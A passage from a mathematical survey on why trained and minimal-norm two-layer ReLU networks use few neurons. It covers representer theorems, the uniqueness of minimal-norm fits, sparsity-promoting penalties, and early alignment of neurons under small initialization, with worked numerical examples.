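The network can gain a neuron at every step, so it may end up with more than n neurons before the loss is close to its minimum. Each step also requires finding the best neuron, which is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor, as Bach shows. He leaves open whether some polynomial-time algorithm could keep the statistical advantages of the variation norm without solving this problem exactly.

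The theorem doesn't involve gradient descent either. The gradient flow of an infinitely wide network may converge to an optimal measure that is not extreme.

### From splines to deep networks

In the 1970s, before the idea was used for neural networks, mathematicians studied how to recover a measure from finitely many observations by minimizing its total mass. Bartolucci and colleagues describe early theorems for bounded domains in which the solutions are finite sums of point masses, proved using the Krein–Milman theorem. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, cite a 1975 work on splines by Fisher and Jerome and a 2007 machine-learning paper by Rosset and colleagues. Bach applied the argument to two-layer networks whose weight vectors, including the biases, lie on a sphere.

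Parhi and Nowak removed the restriction to a bounded set of neurons. If biases are free, a neuron's kink can be arbitrarily far from the origin. In a sequence of better and better networks, the kinks might then move off to infinity without the networks approaching any solution, so the existence of a solution has to be proved separately. Parhi and Nowak proved it for a penalty that leaves affine functions (a linear function plus a constant) unpenalized. For n examples with d-dimensional inputs that do not all lie in one hyperplane, some solution consists of an affine function plus at most n − d − 1 ReLU neurons.

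With one input and three examples, for example, a straight line plus one kink is enough. With 100 examples and ten inputs, the bound is 89 neurons. Parhi and Nowak also prove that no kink in a solution is farther from the origin than the farthest training input. A neuron with its kink beyond all the data would use weight unnecessarily, because it would be affine on the training inputs and the free affine function could replace it.

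The result also applies to the ordinary weight decay objective, provided the penalty covers the input and output weights but not the biases or the affine part. Once the width is at least n − d − 1, the best network of that width also solves the problem over all functions, and adding neurons cannot lower the penalized loss. Training may not reach this global minimum.

Bartolucci and colleagues penalize affine functions as well as neurons, and they penalize neurons with distant kinks more heavily. In one of their examples, a ReLU neuron with unit input weights and a kink at distance t from the origin has a penalty of 1 + t² per unit of output weight, so the penalty for a kink at distance 10 is 101 times that for a kink through the origin. Their theorem then gives a bound of n neurons, with no separate affine function added. It also covers many activations besides the ReLU.

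For certain spaces of functions built from kernels, *Sparse Representer Theorems for Learning in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Wang, Xu and Yan, 2023) replaces the bound n with the rank of a matrix computed from the data, which can be smaller. A similar reduction is possible for ReLU networks without biases. If one input is twice another, every neuron's output on the first is twice its output on the second. The two examples then count as one when we look for linear dependence, so we can remove one more neuron.

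*Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to networks with several hidden layers. An earlier result for deep networks by Parhi and Nowak required linear layers of fixed finite width between the hidden layers, but the new theorem does not. The norm in the new theorem is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' outgoing weight vectors over all layers.

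The proof starts from an optimal network of infinite width and records each layer's outputs on the n training examples. Each layer only has to reproduce a finite list of numbers, and the extreme-point argument applies to one layer at a time, starting with the last. If the next layer has k neurons, the current layer has to match n·k numbers, so it needs at most n·k neurons.

The bound therefore grows by a factor of n with each layer back from the output. For 100 examples, one output and three hidden layers, it is 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, 10,000 in the middle one and 1,000,000 in the first.

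## When every minimal-norm solution has few neurons, and when it does not

The representer theorem guarantees one well-chosen solution with few neurons. Training may end at another solution with the same norm, so the other solutions matter too. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Some minimal-norm solution has at most n neurons.
- Every minimal-norm solution has finitely many neurons.
- The minimal-norm solution has the fewest neurons of any network that fits the data.

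The representer theorem proves only the claim about *some* solution. Whether every solution is finite depends on whether the norm includes the biases. Whether the solution is the sparsest possible depends on the data as well. (Here "neurons" means distinct directions.)

### Four points and three fits

Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). At least three quite different functions pass through them:

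- 2σ(x − 1.5), which has one kink;
- σ(x − 1) + σ(x − 2), which has two kinks;
- the curve that equals 0 up to x = 1, (x − 1)² from there to x = 2, and 2x − 3 after that.

Like the rounded ramp earlier, the curve needs infinitely many neurons. The three functions differ only between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 1.5 they equal 0, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Fit | Neurons | Norm with free biases | Norm with penalized biases |
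|---|---|---|---|
| One kink at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Quadratic curve | infinitely many | 2 | 3.620 |

With free biases, the norm of each fit is its total change of slope. No fit can have a norm below 2, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two. So all three fits have minimal norm, and minimizing the norm does not favor one neuron over infinitely many.

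When biases are penalized, a unit change of slope at x adds √(1 + x²) to the norm. Every fit with a total slope change of 2 is flat up to x = 1 and has slope 2 from x = 2 onwards. It passes through (2, 1) only if the average position of its slope changes is 1.5. The function √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, so its average over several positions is larger than its value at their mean. Putting the whole change at 1.5 therefore gives a smaller norm than spreading it out in any way.

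This comparison covers only the fits that previously tied with the single neuron. To rule out all others, we use a function η that is zero outside the interval from 0 to 3 and piecewise linear inside it, with corners only at the four inputs. Integrating by parts twice shows that ∫ η f″ dx equals the sum, over the four inputs, of η's change of slope times the label, so the integral is the same for every fit f. If |η(x)| ≤ √(1 + x²) everywhere, this integral is a lower bound on the norm of every fit.

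If η(1) ≈ 1.387 and η(2) ≈ 2.219, the line between them touches √(1 + x²) from below at x = 1.5. The bound is then 3.606, and a fit that attains it can bend only at 1.5. The single neuron is therefore the unique minimum, even if the network can also add an unpenalized straight line.

The function η plays the same role here as the dual function g in the margin problem. For free biases the condition on η is |η| ≤ 1, and the best η equals 1 on the whole interval from 1 to 2. A fit can therefore bend upwards anywhere in that interval and still be optimal.

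The single neuron's norm is only about 1.2% smaller than that of the fit with two kinks. The gap also depends on where the data lie. If we move all four points 10 to the right, the norms are 23.0868 and 23.0870. The minimal-norm solution is still unique, but training would have to minimize the norm with extreme precision to find it.

### With free biases, ties are the rule

*Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) describes all the minimal-norm solutions for one input, with free biases and a free straight line. When the data points are joined by straight segments, the slope changes by some amount, possibly zero, at each interior point. The minimal-norm solution is unique exactly when no two neighbouring changes have the same sign, and it then consists of the joined segments. Otherwise there are uncountably many solutions. With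 three points the solution is always unique. With 100 points, if none of the 98 changes is zero, they must alternate in sign for the solution to be unique.

Each neighbouring pair with the same sign creates a triangle in which solutions can differ. In the four-point example, the triangle has corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1). Any convex curve that passes through the data and follows the segments outside the triangle is a solution.

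The tied solutions always include some with few kinks. If the slope changes a and b at neighbouring points have the same sign, replacing them with a single change a + b at their weighted average position leaves the norm the same. A run of k changes of the same sign therefore needs only k/2 kinks, rounded up. Debarre and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a sparsest solution in time proportional to the number of points. If k is odd and at least 3, there are infinitely many sparsest solutions.

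The same description holds for regression with a strictly convex loss and a penalty on the norm. All solutions then make the same predictions at the training inputs, so they are the minimal-norm fits to those predictions.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) gives an equivalent description for finite networks and bounds their errors. If the labels come from a function whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value, then no minimal-norm solution is steeper than L either. With m evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, every minimal-norm solution stays within 2L/m of the true function. For 100 inputs this bound is 0.02L whether the solution has 50 kinks or 50,000, so minimal-norm solutions are accurate in this setting even when they are not sparse.

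### With penalized biases, the solution is unique

Boursier and Flammarion proved that penalizing the biases removes all these ties for one-dimensional inputs, if the network includes an unpenalized affine term. The minimal-norm fit is then unique and has at most one kink between neighbouring inputs, so at most n − 1 in total. Merging two kinks in the same gap would lower the norm, as in the four-point example.

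The free line is necessary for this uniqueness result. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) gives an example without a free line, using two data points, (−√3, 1) and (√3, 1). A single neuron with zero input weight and a bias of 1 gives the constant function 1, with norm 1. Two neurons with output weights ½ also fit the data with norm 1. Their vectors of input weight and bias are (√3/2, ½) and (−√3/2, ½). Every mixture of the two networks is also a solution, so the value at x = 0 can be anything from 0.5 to 1. A mixture that gives both networks nonzero weight uses three neurons, one more than the number of examples.

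A small change to the data can break this kind of tie. If the inputs are z and −z for some z > 1, the constant still has norm 1 and the pair has norm 2/√(1 + z²), so they tie only at z = √3. With free biases, however, the ties in the four-point example remain after any small change to the data.

### When the unique solution is also the sparsest

A unique solution can still have more kinks than necessary. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the solution has the fewest possible kinks if the data never contain six consecutive points for which the line segments joining them form a path that always bends in the same direction.

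A stretch of k such points, for k of at least 4, needs at least (k − 2)/2 kinks, rounded up, but a minimal-norm fit can have k − 3, one in each inner gap. Both numbers are 1 for four points and 2 for five. Six is the smallest k for which they differ, because two kinks are enough but a minimal-norm fit can have three.

Using the third gap can then give a smaller norm. For example, the slope between the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 12), (2, 33) and (3, 55) changes by 1, 10, 10 and 1. The only fit with two kinks merges the first two changes into one kink at about −0.09 and the last two into another at about 1.09. Its norm is 27.32. A fit with three kinks leaves the small changes at −1 and 2 and merges the two large ones at 0.5. Its norm is 26.01. The minimal-norm network therefore has at least three neurons, although two are enough to fit the data.

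When the data bend in one direction over a longer stretch, the minimal-norm fit can have many more kinks than necessary. For 35 random points that bend in one direction throughout, Boursier and Flammarion report that the minimal-norm fit is rarely among the sparsest. The sparsest fits have 17 kinks, while the minimal-norm fit seems able to come close to the upper limit of 34. A smooth target such as a parabola produces this kind of data, but a piecewise linear target with a few well-separated corners does not.

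For classification with one input, Boursier and Flammarion proved, without any condition on the data, that every largest-margin classifier with penalized biases and a free line has the fewest kinks possible at that margin. If the labels switch three times along the input axis, the classifier has two kinks and three linear regions, compared with the bound of 163 regions for the endpoint of gradient flow. Boursier and Flammarion believe the largest-margin classifier is unique, but this question remains open.

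They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small regression problem with weight decay of strength 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When it left them out, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function looked almost smooth in places. Adding a free line to the networks made little difference.

This contrast depended on the initial weights. When they were small, both penalties led to sparse functions. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the training method, which treats biases like any other weights and so keeps them small even without a penalty. We therefore cannot conclude from sparsity alone that the explicit penalty caused it.

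### Many inputs and strict convexity

de Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that every minimal-norm solution has finitely many neurons for any number of inputs. Their penalty has the form |v|·N(w), where w includes the bias and N scales with w. For the variation norm, N is the ordinary length ‖w‖.

A function that scales in this way cannot be strictly convex, because it is linear along every ray from the origin. De Dios and Bruna therefore require only what they call effective strict convexity. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, the equality

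N(λw + (1 − λ)w′) = λN(w) + (1 − λ)N(w′)

may hold only if w and w′ are proportional. Ordinary length has this property, because the triangle inequality is strict unless two vectors point the same way.

Merging two neurons may not reduce a norm that leaves out the biases. In the four-point example, the neurons σ(x − 1) and σ(x − 2) have the vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2), which add up to (2, −3), the vector of the single neuron 2σ(x − 1.5). Without the biases, the two neurons have total length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the merged neuron. With the biases, their total length is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650, while the merged neuron has length √13 ≈ 3.606.

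The general proof also merges neurons. A cell is the set of all weight vectors with a given activation pattern, including its boundary. Within a cell, a neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in its weights, so neurons in the same cell with output weights of the same sign can merge into one without changing any training output. If N is effectively strictly convex and the neurons' directions differ, merging lowers the penalty. For the same reason, an infinitely wide network that spreads its weight across a cell cannot be optimal.

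The dual function g gives a short proof for the largest-margin problem. In a given cell,

g(u) = c·u, where c = Σ p_i y_i x_i over the examples on which the cell's neurons are active.

Let M > 0 be the maximum of |g| over unit vectors. Suppose two different unit vectors u and u′ in the same cell both have g = M. Their midpoint is also in the cell, because cells are convex, and g equals M there too. But the midpoint has length less than 1, so stretching it to length 1 gives a vector in the cell with g above M, which is impossible. So each cell contains at most one direction with g = M and, by the same argument, at most one with g = −M.

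In every optimal network, however wide, all neurons lie at such directions, so there are at most twice as many neurons as activation patterns. This bound requires finitely many training inputs, so it does not cover the earlier example, which had a whole circle of inputs.

De Dios and Bruna's bound on the number of neurons is finite, but it is a power of n whose exponent grows in proportion to the input dimension. In high dimension, the bound is far larger than the n neurons of the representer theorem.

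However, the neurons in every solution have directions from the same short list. De Dios and Bruna show that if two solutions have a neuron in the same cell, those neurons point in the same direction. The average of the two solutions is also optimal, so if the directions differed, merging the two neurons would lower the norm below its minimum. Solutions can therefore differ only in the output weight on each direction.

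If the training outputs of the listed directions are linearly independent, the data determine these weights, so the solution is unique and has at most n neurons. In the example with inputs ±√3, the three directions produce the outputs (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). These are linearly dependent, which is why there are infinitely many solutions.

De Dios and Bruna leave open the question of when a minimal-norm solution has the fewest neurons possible. The six-point example shows that a minimal-norm solution can have more neurons than necessary, even with one input.

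### Label noise and weight noise

Noise during training can also act as a penalty, and its effect on sparsity depends on where it is added. One method adds a small random error to the label at each step of stochastic gradient descent. Blanc and colleagues showed that this process eventually settles near perfect fits that locally minimize the average squared gradient of the network's output.

De Dios and Bruna worked out the corresponding penalty for ReLU neurons. Apart from a factor that depends only on the activation pattern, a neuron's penalty is |v| times its root-mean-square output on the training inputs. In the four-point example, this product is 1.58 for the single neuron and 1.59 for the quadratic curve built from neurons active on the last two points, so label noise also favours merging.

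Their proof of effective strict convexity covers only neurons in what they call the bulk of the data, where any small change to a neuron's input weights or bias changes its output on at least one training point. When the input is one-dimensional, such a neuron must be active on at least two training points. If a neuron is active on only one, its input weight and bias can change together without changing its output there, so the proof does not determine its direction.

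Hanin describes the minimizers under label noise as the whole set of tied solutions, up to assumptions about the derivative of the ReLU. That set seems too large, because merging two neurons that are active on the same two or more points lowers the label-noise penalty unless they already share a kink.

Another method, Langevin dynamics, adds noise directly to the weights. In the mean-field limit, this amounts to minimizing the loss minus a multiple of the entropy of the distribution over neurons. Entropy is higher when the distribution is more spread out, and it is minus infinity when the distribution is concentrated on finitely many points. The optimum is therefore a smooth density that covers infinitely many directions, and training never makes the distribution sparse as long as the noise stays at a fixed level.

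### Penalties that reward fewer neurons

When biases are unpenalized, an absolute-value penalty is the same for one large change of slope as for many small ones that add up to it. Nakhleh and Nowak replace each absolute value with its p-th power, with p between 0 and 1. For one input variable, with the biases and a straight-line term unpenalized, the penalty is the sum of |v_j w_j|^p.

This penalty increases when a kink is split into several. In the four-point example with p = ½, it is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single kink and 2 for the two kinks. For ten equal kinks spread symmetrically around 1.5, it would be 4.47, and it grows without limit as the number of kinks increases.

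Nakhleh and Nowak proved that, for any p below 1 and n data points on a line, every global minimizer has at most n − 2 neurons. Each one also minimizes the ordinary norm with free biases, so the new penalty selects among solutions that tie under that norm. For all but finitely many values of p, the solution is unique, except that on symmetric data, fits with the same set of absolute slope changes can tie. When p is below some threshold p* that depends on the data, the solution is also a sparsest fit.

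The proof describes each candidate fit by its slopes at the data points where those slopes can vary. These slopes range over a box, on which the new penalty is strictly concave. A strictly concave function on a box attains its minimum only at corners, so only finitely many fits can be minimizers. As p tends to zero, each fit's penalty tends to its number of kinks, so for small enough p the minimizers are fits with the fewest kinks.

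The six-point example shows that p may have to be well below 1 for the fit with fewer kinks to have the smaller penalty. The penalty is 2·11^p for the fit with two kinks and 2 + 20^p for the fit with three. At p = 1 both equal 22. At p = 0.5 the three-kink fit still has the smaller penalty, 6.47 against 6.63. At p = 0.4 the two-kink fit does, 5.22 against 5.31. The switch happens at about p = 0.44. In the four-point example, any p below 1 is enough, as it is whenever no more than two consecutive slope changes have the same sign.

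With several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak apply the p-th power to every component of every vector v_j w_j, including the bias. Every global minimizer then has at most n active neurons. The proof shifts output weights without changing the fit, as in the earlier method of removing neurons one at a time. The new penalty is strictly concave for small shifts, so shifting in at least one of two opposite directions lowers it.

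For small enough p, the minimizer has the fewest nonzero input weights and biases across its active neurons, but not necessarily the fewest neurons. Two neurons that each depend on two inputs can have a lower penalty than one neuron that depends on ten. The penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the data can change which network is sparsest.

With the new penalty, the problem is no longer convex over the space of all possible neurons, as it is with the ordinary norm. The theorems cover only global minimizers, which gradient-based training may not find. Nakhleh and Nowak also have no efficient way to compute p*. Their proof could be used to estimate it, but only by listing an exponential number of corners.

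An experiment tested the idea on six points, (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with networks of 80 neurons. The sparsest fit has three neurons. The algorithm repeatedly solves a weighted absolute-value problem that penalizes small weights more heavily. After 100,000 epochs, only the run with p = 0.4 had reached three neurons. The runs with p = 0.7 and p = 1 each kept one small extra neuron, while the optimizer Adam with ordinary weight decay left far more.

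For these data, the three-neuron fit is the unique global minimizer for every p below 1, including 0.7. The extra neuron at p = 0.7 therefore appeared because the optimization did not reach the global minimizer.

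## How neurons gather on a few directions during training

The sparsity results so far concern networks of minimal norm, which training may never reach. When the initial weights are small, a different mechanism, called early alignment, limits the number of directions at the very start of training. The neurons turn towards a few directions that depend on the data while their weights are still too small to affect the output much, and the weights grow only afterwards.

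### Turning first, growing later

Under gradient flow, the weights of a neuron v·σ(w·x) follow

dw/dt = v·D(w) and dv/dt = w·D(w), with D(w) = (1/n)·Σ r_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active. The number r_i is the rate at which raising the output on example i would lower its loss. If the loss is half the squared error, r_i = y_i − f(x_i). For the logistic loss, r_i = y_i/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))).

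The other neurons affect this one only through the outputs f(x_i). While all the weights are small, the outputs are close to zero, so r_i is close to y_i for the squared error and to y_i/2 for the logistic loss. Each neuron's weights then change almost independently of the other neurons.

Suppose |v| = ‖w‖ at the start, which gradient flow preserves. The output weight then keeps its sign, s = ±1. Let u = w/‖w‖ be the neuron's direction, and let

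G(u) = (1/n)·Σ r_i σ(u·x_i), summed over all n examples.

The two equations become

du/dt = s·(D(u) − G(u)·u) and d(log ‖w‖)/dt = s·G(u).

The first is steepest ascent of G on the unit sphere if s = 1, and steepest descent if s = −1, so each neuron turns towards a critical direction of G. The second gives the neuron's growth rate. G has the same form as the function J from the analysis of infinitely wide networks, except that G's example weights are fixed.

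Neither right-hand side contains ‖w‖, so the time a neuron's weights take to turn doesn't depend on how small they are. Growing from size λ to size 1 takes them a time proportional to log(1/λ), so if λ is small enough, they finish turning before they reach size 1.

In the XOR example, the inputs (±1, 0) have label +1 and the inputs (0, ±1) have label −1. With the logistic loss, G(u) = (|u₁| − |u₂|)/8, which has its maxima at (±1, 0) and its minima at (0, ±1). A neuron with a positive output weight reaches one of the maxima within about 10 units of time, unless it starts exactly at a minimum. It then takes another 110 units to grow by a factor of a million.

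G depends only on the data and the loss, not on the network's width, so going from a hundred neurons to a million puts more neurons on the same four directions without adding new directions. In general, G is linear within each activation pattern, so each pattern has at most one critical direction, as at a KKT point, and many have none.

### From the first account to precise theorems

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, gave the first account of early alignment. They argued that, in the limit of infinitely small initial weights, a network of any width ends up computing one of finitely many functions, which depend only on the training data.

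One experiment used a network of 200 neurons and five training points, with inputs from −2 to 2 and labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. When the random initial weights were scaled down to a tenth or less, the network usually joined the points with straight segments. With larger initial weights, it produced a much less regular curve. In another experiment, the training points came from a W-shaped target, and the neurons' kinks gathered at the target's corners.

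This account doesn't bound how long the turning takes, so it cannot show, for any particular initial size, that alignment finishes before growth begins. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) proves such a bound for classification data in which any two inputs have a positive cosine similarity if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. Let μ be the smallest of these cosines in absolute value. After a time of order (log n)/√μ, every neuron with a positive output weight is either active on exactly the positive examples or inactive on all the data. The same holds for negative output weights and negative examples. The neurons keep these patterns for the rest of training, and if some are active on the positive examples and others on the negative ones, the loss falls to zero like 1/t.

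The theorem requires extremely small initial weights. For 100 examples and μ = 0.25, ignoring constants, their scale must be below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ divided by the square root of the width. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Min and colleagues used an ordinary Gaussian initialization with a small variance in their experiments.

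*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) covers much more general data, for both regression and classification. The initial weights have size λ/√m, where m is the network's width. The threshold for λ depends on the data and on how many exceptional neurons are allowed, but not on m, so the theorem also covers infinitely wide networks.

Let D_max be the greatest length of D(w), and let ε be any fixed number below 1/3. At time ε·log(1/λ)/D_max, each neuron other than the exceptions is either close to a critical direction of G or inactive on all the data. The weights are still tiny then. For example, if λ = 10⁻⁶ is below the threshold and ε = 0.1, no output weight has grown by more than a factor of 16.

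The exceptions are neurons that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, which can take arbitrarily long to turn. The theorem also assumes that G has no saddle points, because neurons can linger near them. This assumption always holds for two-dimensional inputs but can fail in higher dimensions.

Some critical directions matter more than others, because the height of G determines how fast a neuron grows. In the time it takes neurons at the highest maximum to grow by a factor of a million, neurons at a maximum half as high grow by a factor of a thousand. If they all started at the same size, each slower neuron then contributes about a millionth as much to the output as a faster one.

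Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved this for classification in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. As the initial scale shrinks, the dominant neurons all lie where |G| is largest, and the rest are negligible. This holds until the weights reach a size that does not depend on the initial scale. Up to then, the network behaves like a small one with a single neuron per dominant direction. The proof uses a very slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of inputs. It also holds the width fixed while the initial scale shrinks, so it does not apply to infinitely wide networks.

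### How many directions remain

Once the outputs are no longer near zero, the numbers r_i change and the neurons can turn again. Any claim about the number of directions at the end of training therefore needs a separate proof, and such proofs exist only for special kinds of data.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies the case of linearly separable data in which every example x with label y has a counterpart −x with label −y. The network uses the leaky ReLU, max(z, γz), which has a small positive slope γ for negative inputs. The contributions of x and −x combine to make G linear, so it has one maximum, in the direction of the average of y_i x_i, and one minimum, in the opposite direction.

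The neurons form two groups, and the network behaves like one with two neurons. Later in training, both groups turn again, onto the line of the largest-margin linear classifier. If the initial weights are small enough, a network with m neurons reaches the largest possible margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 99.8% for ten neurons.

Tsoy and Konstantinov analysed XOR-like data, which are not linearly separable, with tight, symmetric clusters around (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) and possibly further input coordinates. The dominant directions are those of the four clusters. A random neuron has about a one in four chance of ending up at any given one, because it needs the right output sign and must start on the right side. With 20 neurons, the chance that at least one direction gets no neuron is roughly 1.3%.

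Their result for the end of training depends on the assumption that a network with one neuron per cluster converges to four equally large neurons in those directions. They proved that this limit is a strict local optimum of the margin problem, and simulations supported the assumption. When they trained 4,096 neurons on two-dimensional data, almost all of them ended up pointing in one of four directions.

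When the experiment was repeated with an angle of 60 degrees between the clusters of the two classes, the neurons again gathered on four directions, at the extrema of G. These differed from the directions of the clusters, because the best direction for a positive neuron is at right angles to the negative clusters, 30 degrees from the nearest positive cluster.

When inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, as high-dimensional inputs often are, the neurons can gather on just two directions. In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) trained only the input weights of a leaky ReLU network and fixed its output weights at ±1/√m. For Gaussian inputs, their near-orthogonality condition requires the dimension to grow roughly like n², where n is the number of examples, so 100 examples need on the order of 10,000 dimensions.

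At a KKT point, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the inputs. Frei and colleagues show that every example has a positive multiplier and that the cross terms between inputs are too small to change any signs, so a neuron with a positive output weight is positive on exactly the positive examples. All such neurons have the same activation pattern and therefore the same weights. The same argument applies to the neurons with negative output weights.

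Gradient flow reaches the two-direction solution from any starting point, not just from small initial weights, and the solution is the unique global optimum of the margin problem. But its decision boundary is linear, so it generalizes poorly on some data. When the inputs come from XOR clusters with so much high-dimensional noise that they are nearly orthogonal, the network fits every training example but has 50% error on new data.

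Ordinary ReLUs behave differently on orthogonal inputs. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) note in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that G then has on the order of 2ⁿ critical directions. If a neuron starts inactive on an example, that example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient, and the other examples cannot activate the neuron on it because their inputs are orthogonal to it. When all labels equal 1, each neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the inputs on which it started active, and twenty examples have about a million such sums.

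Boursier and Flammarion cite an earlier result that in a network of at least about 2ⁿ neurons, the neurons point in only two directions at the end of training. They conjecture that for widths between n and 2ⁿ, the final number of directions grows with n.

Safran and colleagues' bound on the number of linear regions, for networks with one real input, holds for any initialization. To prove that the loss falls low enough for the bound to apply, they use large initial input weights, with a standard deviation that grows at least as fast as n². These weights keep the kinks from moving much before the network classifies every example correctly, so early alignment plays no part. Boursier and Flammarion cite work by Shevchenko and colleagues (2022) that suggests noisy training in the mean-field limit also leads to solutions with few neurons.

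### When too few directions are left

When neurons gather on a few directions, the network can end up with a smaller margin than it could otherwise reach. Let w* be the unit vector of the largest-margin linear classifier for some separable data. Lyu and colleagues add three examples with label +1. One lies far out along w*, and the other two lie at εw* ± Kq, where q is a unit vector orthogonal to w*, K is large and ε is small.

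The distant example dominates G, so the neurons gather along w*, and training ends with a network equivalent to a single leaky neuron in that direction. This network classifies everything correctly, but its scores on the other two added examples are very small. The same failure was possible in the two-point example, but a wide network was very likely to avoid it. Here, if the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow fails this way at any width with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m).

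In regression, alignment can even prevent the network from fitting the data. Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that infinitely small initial weights sometimes leave the equivalent of one neuron, which is too few. Boursier and Flammarion proved that this also happens with finite initial weights. The points (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1) satisfy their conditions. Two neurons can fit them exactly, for example

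σ(0.1 − x) + 1.11σ(x).

With biases, each input x becomes the vector (x, 1). The only critical direction is the average of y_i·(x_i, 1), which is proportional to (0, 1). All positive neurons that are active on at least one point turn toward this direction and together produce a constant output. This constant grows until it reaches 0.7, the average label, where training stops. In general, the network's predictions at the three points converge to those of the least-squares line.

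At that stage the errors y_i − f(x_i) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A new positive neuron active only on the right-hand point would reduce the loss, but none is left. Neurons with negative output weights cannot help. To reduce the loss by lowering the middle prediction, such a neuron would need an output at the middle point greater than the average of its outputs at the other two, which is impossible because σ is convex.

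The failure occurs at every width, including infinite width, if λ is below a threshold that depends only on the data. The theorems that infinitely wide networks reach a global optimum do not apply here, because they assume differentiable activations or infinitely many examples, which keep neurons in every direction. With a ReLU and finitely many examples, early alignment can leave whole regions of directions without neurons.

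The theorem assumes that |v| is at least ‖w‖ for every neuron at the start of training, so output weights never change sign. Without this assumption, some output weights do change sign, and the network fits these three points. On another data set, however, a network without this restriction ended up equivalent to one with five neurons when eight were necessary. Whether the same failure can occur in classification is an open question.

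Not fitting the training data perfectly can also be an advantage. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) study labels of the form y = β·x + noise, using a network with d inputs and no biases. As the number of examples n grows, D(w) approaches its average over the whole data distribution, with an error of order √(d·log(n)/n) in every direction at once. If the distribution is symmetric, this average has only two critical directions, which are opposite each other.

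They prove that once the number of examples exceeds order d³ log d, these two directions persist to the end of training, whatever the width. The network then computes an almost linear function, made of one least-squares fit for each half of the data, and does not fit the noise even when it is wide enough to fit every label. They use the term "optimization threshold" for the number of examples at which this begins. The proof needs restrictive assumptions, including a gap in the data around the hyperplane β·x = 0.

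The experiments do not use that gap. With five Gaussian inputs and 10,000 neurons, the threshold was about 3,000 examples. Below it, the network fitted the training data but had a much larger error on new data than least squares. Above it, the test loss was close to the noise level. With 500 examples, 31% of the neurons had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the least-squares solution. With 5,000 examples, 91% did. The remaining neurons had little effect on the output.

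Ignoring part of the data does more harm when that part is useful. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a deep image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 image. In the training set, the digit always revealed the image's class. They then tested how well the network's last-layer features could predict the class when the digits were random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. In one version of the test, it fell by about eight percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. This drop is consistent with the network losing features other than the digit as training continues, but their theorems are about two-layer networks and do not cover this deep one.

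### Directions, rank and active neurons

Several of these papers measure the stable rank of the matrix of input weights instead of counting directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value. It equals k if the matrix consists of k orthogonal components of equal strength, and very weak components hardly affect it. In the setting of Min and colleagues, its limiting value is at most 2. Frei and colleagues prove that with a smoothed leaky ReLU, small initial weights and nearly orthogonal data, a single step of gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant that does not depend on the width, the dimension or the number of examples.

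But a low stable rank does not imply few directions. A thousand equally long neurons spread evenly around a circle have a stable rank of 2. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) reports experiments on orthogonal inputs in which the stable rank of wide ReLU networks also tended to 2, while that of leaky ReLU networks with a large slope tended to 1. If each of many neurons points in the direction of the sum of a random half of n orthogonal inputs of length 1, the stable rank is about 2n/(n + 1), which is close to 2 for large n, although the neurons can have nearly 2ⁿ different directions.

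| Network of m neurons | Active neurons | Distinct directions | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLUs on symmetric separable data | m | 2 | 1 |
| ReLUs in the four XOR directions, equally strong | m | 4 | 2 |
| Equal neurons spread evenly around a circle | m | m | 2 |
| Sums of random halves of 20 orthogonal inputs | m | up to about a million | about 1.9 |

Early alignment does not remove neurons that respond to the data, either. In the gradient descent theorem of Frei and colleagues, the weights of every neuron grow without bound. Training leaves all the neurons that share a direction active, though we can merge them afterwards.

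These results depend on small initial weights, except for the gradient-flow theorem for nearly orthogonal data and the bound for one real input. Frei and colleagues tested the effect of initialization size by training ReLU networks of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. With TensorFlow's default initialization, the stable rank never fell below 74. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it quickly fell to 3.25 and rose again only when the network began to overfit. The two networks had almost the same training and test accuracies.

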